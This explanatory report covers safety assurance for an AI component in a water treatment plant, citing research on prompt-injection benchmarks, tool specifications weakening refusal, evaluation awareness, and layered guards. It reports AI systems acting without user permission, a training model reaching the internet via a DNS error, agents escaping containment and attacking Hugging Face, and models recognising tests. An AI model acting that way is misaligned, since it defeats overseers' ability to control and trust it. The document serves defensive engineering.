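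If every forbidden request fails, engineers know that the software enforces the limits they tested. They should also check that permitted requests still succeed. This testing works well for a few numerical limits, but it is much weaker for a tool that runs commands on a computer, because no list of test requests could cover everything such a tool can do.

Engineers can separately measure how often the AI component tries to exceed its permissions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did poorly on this kind of test. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on "scope authorization". It continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools when doing so might be unsafe. The plant's controls would have to refuse fewer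 requests from a model that did well on such a test, but the model's score would not show that the controls work.

### Confirming that isolation is in place

A network diagram shows only what the engineers intended, so they test what they built by trying to connect from the AI component's computer to an outside address and to the dosing controls. Every attempt should fail, and the gateway should record each attempt to reach the outside. The engineers also overload the set-point service to test whether the dosing controls still finish each check on time.

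These tests have to cover every way out of the network. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a configuration error in DNS, the system that converts internet names into addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A test that only tried to open a web page might have missed this route. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

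OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions, or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they fail, this shows only that the isolation withstood those models on the network as it was at the time. The water plant should therefore repeat its tests after every network change and whenever it installs a more capable model.

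### Long runs with several tools

Tests of single tool calls can miss harm that builds up over several calls, such as when one call files a ticket that removes a chlorine sensor just before another raises the dose. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI recommends evaluations that match the length and variety of real runs, and that check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to as well as whether each action is allowed. OpenAI turned failures it had observed into tests, and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

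The plant's engineers can replay a year of river measurements through a simulated plant while several tools fail at once. Each of the four tools can be normal, wrong, late, missing or hostile, which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Twenty-five well-chosen runs can cover every pair of states for any two tools, such as a hostile ticket system with a missing forecast. If all 25 pass, no pair of faults in the form tested caused an overdose. Most combinations of three faults remain untested, as do the same faults in a different order.

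### Why tests of the model alone are not enough

A supplier may offer safety results for its model as a chatbot, but the model can behave differently once it has tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small openly available model, on the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot, but 3% as an agent with a role description, instructions for using tools and specifications of the tools.

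To find out which addition was responsible, the researchers took 400 harmful requests and had another model rewrite each one as a harmless request, changing as little as possible. They used 70% of these pairs to calculate a "refusal direction", which is the average difference in the model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. They then scored the remaining requests by how strongly the model's activity pointed in that direction. The table gives the probability that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing:

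| Input to the model | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Specifications with nonsense words in the original format | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

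The tool specifications caused the largest drop in all three models. Length was not the main reason, since the models scored at least 0.867 with a chatbot input of about the same length. Rewriting the specifications as plain text reversed at least half of the drop, but replacing their words with nonsense made little difference. Pan and colleagues conclude that the structured format weakens refusal more than the content does. They suggest that models may have learned during training to treat this format as a signal to act.

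They also tested this explanation by changing Llama's internal activity to counteract the format's effect. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, but a stronger correction made 77.5% of the responses unusable.

The proposed safeguard, SafeKeep, first asks the model to judge each request using plain-text specifications. If it judges the request safe, it receives the structured specifications and carries out the task. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%, compared with 45.0% when the model judged requests using the structured specifications. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing more harmful requests with the structured format (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

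The internal measurements come only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a larger model may not show the same drop from 58% to 3%. But the result is enough to reject chatbot tests as evidence that an agent is safe. The plant's engineers need to test the AI component with the exact tool specifications it will use, and repeat the tests if they rewrite a specification.

### Benchmark scores and failure rates

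Agent-safety benchmarks do test models with tools. AgentHarm contains 176 harmful requests and 176 similar harmless ones. InjecAgent contains 1,054 prompt injection cases, in a basic version and an "enhanced" version that also tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Without any added safeguard, Pan and colleagues measured:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Basic injections that succeeded | Enhanced injections that succeeded |
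|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 22.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 56.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The extra instruction made attacks more successful against Llama and Qwen but much less successful against Gemini, so a score can depend heavily on the wording of the attacks. GPT-5.4 mini resisted every injection but refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, so a good result on one benchmark does not predict a good result on another. All four models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026.

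The failure rate in service also depends on how often the tested situations arise, which a benchmark score does not measure. For example, a component that obeys 2% of planted instructions will obey about one every 50 years if an attacker plants one a year, but about two a day if the attacker plants 100 a day.

Models can often recognise benchmarks too. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified almost all tasks from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic. OpenAI therefore replays recent conversations and has the new model write the last reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these as tests. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur after release. Its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were roughly ten times larger.

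OpenAI's method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but behaviour that rare could still be far too frequent for a safety function. If the plant's component made four dose requests an hour and one in 200,000 was dangerous, there would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous requests an hour, which is 20 times the SIL 2 limit.

### What failure-free tests can prove

If each test has probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers who see no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 tests with no failures, for example, the upper limit is about 1%.

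This rule gives the 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years, that engineers need for SIL 2. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million hours in total.

Simulation can make this practical for software. The dosing controls collect one request a minute, so 3 million hours correspond to 180 million requests. A test program that sends 1,000 requests a second would finish in 50 hours. The result would cover the controls' logic but not how long the sensors and valves will last, and it would apply only to the kinds of request that the program generates. Sending the same request a million times under the same conditions counts as one test, because ordinary software gives the same answer each time.

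Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of surviving another *n*. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show that an airliner meets its target of 10⁻⁹ critical failures per hour. Aviation engineers can rely on much less testing because they also have evidence from design and review. If this evidence makes them 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely.

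Engineers can also justify a new system's first year of use, then use that year's experience to justify the next, rather than proving its lifetime reliability at the start. For one water plant, about 876 failure-free hours, or five weeks, could support the first year. This would not demonstrate the SIL 2 failure rate, and it would depend on strong evidence from development. Such evidence could be available for the plant's conventional dosing controls, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI components qualify for this approach.

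### Combining guarantees from three layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to combine evidence about several guards. Each guard has a contract, which states that if an assumption holds, the guard guarantees a result with a certain probability. One guard's guarantee provides the assumption for the next. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home and bring water if needed:

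- The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter a room during a rest period.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor.

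Suppose each guarantee holds with probability 0.99. Each layer then fails 1% of the time. In the worst case, no two failures coincide, so at least one layer fails 3% of the time. All three guarantees therefore hold with probability at least 0.97, whether or not the failures are independent. The general rule is:

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.9703, which is almost the same. Independence matters much more for backup systems, such as two chlorine monitors, where only one has to work.

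A probability of 0.97 is still far too low for the water plant. If it applied to each of the component's 96 daily requests, a guarantee would fail about three times a day.

The paper also presents a more precise lower bound that accounts for two layers failing together, but this formula is wrong because it adds back the overlap between each pair of failures without subtracting the cases in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example it gives 0.830, which is above the exact figure of 0.826. Another formula that the paper calls exact gives 0.857 for the same example, so the example's inputs are inconsistent. These errors do not affect the simple rule above.

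### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues claim that at least three independently certified layers are necessary. They argue that a system's instructions are available before it acts, but the state of its surroundings can be determined only by observation, and its movements can be checked only while it is moving. A check made before the system starts therefore cannot cover all three.

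However, their proof shows only that a design with fewer layers must either break one of the paper's requirements or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages within a single component. A single guard that made all three checks in turn would therefore count as support for the claim, so it is hard to see what design could disprove it. The argument supports checking at three different times, but does not show that engineers need three separate components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that separate layers are easier to audit, which is a good practical reason to prefer them.

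The paper also rejects fixed worst-case limits as too conservative for practical use. The invented plant is a counterexample, because it limits the clear-water dose to 1.8 mg/L and can still treat the water. Its rule G-1 checks the water's condition and limits the dose in a few lines of code that an assessor can read. The operator's intentions do not affect whether that dose is safe. For a general-purpose agent, whose instructions and surroundings vary, the three layers are more useful as a checklist.

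The paper contains no experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues leave several problems open:

- They have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities, because each step in an agent's run depends on earlier steps. Combining estimates from several layers also adds to the uncertainty.
- If several layers use the same language model, one fault could affect them all.
- Guarantees should weaken gradually as conditions move away from those tested, but nobody has a suitable way to measure how far the meaning of one plan differs from another.
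- The design covers a single agent, so it does not protect against false information from other agents.
- Engineers still need better ways to turn informal rules into checks, and to limit the delay that three layers add.

If the plant replaced its AI model, the engineers would also have to estimate the probabilities again.

### An assurance case for the water plant

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used a version called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy of claims, each supported by evidence or narrower claims.

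They also list three things engineers have to verify. The specifications must meet the safety requirements, the finished system must meet the specifications, and anything else in the system must not cause unacceptable harm. The third matters for external tools because they usually have many functions the buyer never asked for.

The plant's main claim is that nothing passing between the AI component and its four tools can stop the overdose protection from meeting SIL 2 under the conditions the engineers have analysed. Five narrower claims support it:

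| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The dose limits are right for this plant | hazard analysis, laboratory tests, and records of past storms |
| The dosing controls apply the limits to every request | SIL 2 development records, code review, boundary tests and simulated requests |
| The AI component and its tools cannot interfere with the dosing controls | separate processors, failed connection attempts, and timing tests under overload |
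| The protection's own sensors detect unsafe conditions | calibration records, comparison with laboratory samples, and the makers' failure data |
| The conventional controller takes over when set-points stop | timed tests with the set-point service disconnected |

None of these claims depends on the model's accuracy, its resistance to prompt injection or the quality of the forecast. Underdosing and damage to outside systems are different hazards, so each needs its own assurance case.

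The argument does depend on assumptions about how each tool connects to the plant:

| Tool | Assumption | Event that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data records | the overdose protection does not use them | a configuration check finds the protection reading from the records |
| Water-quality forecast | it can affect dosing only through the AI component's requests | a monitor finds forecast traffic on the control network |
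| Set-point service | it can request a dose but cannot change a limit | a stored limit changes without an approved work order |
| Ticket system | staff do not work on the protection's sensors without approval | a sensor goes offline with no recorded approval |

The engineers also have to monitor their assumptions about the water. For example, the 1.2 mg/L switching level allows only for the fastest recorded drop in how much chlorine the water uses up. If that amount ever drops faster, the level may be too high and the first claim no longer holds.

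### Responding when an assumption fails

The plant should decide in advance what to do when one of these events occurs. OpenAI's rule for its most capable models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), is that staff should pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The water plant cannot wait that long, because dosed water reaches the sensor in ten minutes. It can switch to the conventional controller immediately and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm does little harm.

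Stopping the AI component should not depend on the component itself. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop further model output from research tasks within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build it into each task. At the plant, the dosing controls make the switch.

Engineers should test the monitors as well. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. During the real DNS incident in September, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The replay shows only that the system can detect an attack its developers already knew about, so the September result is stronger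 evidence. The plant's engineers can stage each event in their table, for example by disconnecting a sensor without approval, and check that the alarm sounds.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* adds that they cover operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

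OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or use.

Several of the guidelines would also suit the water plant. OpenAI recommends attacking every service a model could reach during training, storing records where nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. It also recommends tracking whether models detect when they are being tested and setting thresholds at which work must stop.

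Safety arguments differ mainly in how much they rely on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range. At one end, engineers rely entirely on guards, as the water plant does for overdose protection. At the other, they rely on evidence that the AI itself is trustworthy. OpenAI's approach is between the two. It relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access.

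This is hard to avoid for a general-purpose agent, because no simple guard can recognise every dangerous action it might take. But OpenAI has no equivalent of the SIL 2 failure limit for alignment. thezvi is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it. Even then, a supplier's safety case for training could not replace the plant's own, because it would not cover how the model behaves with the plant's tools.
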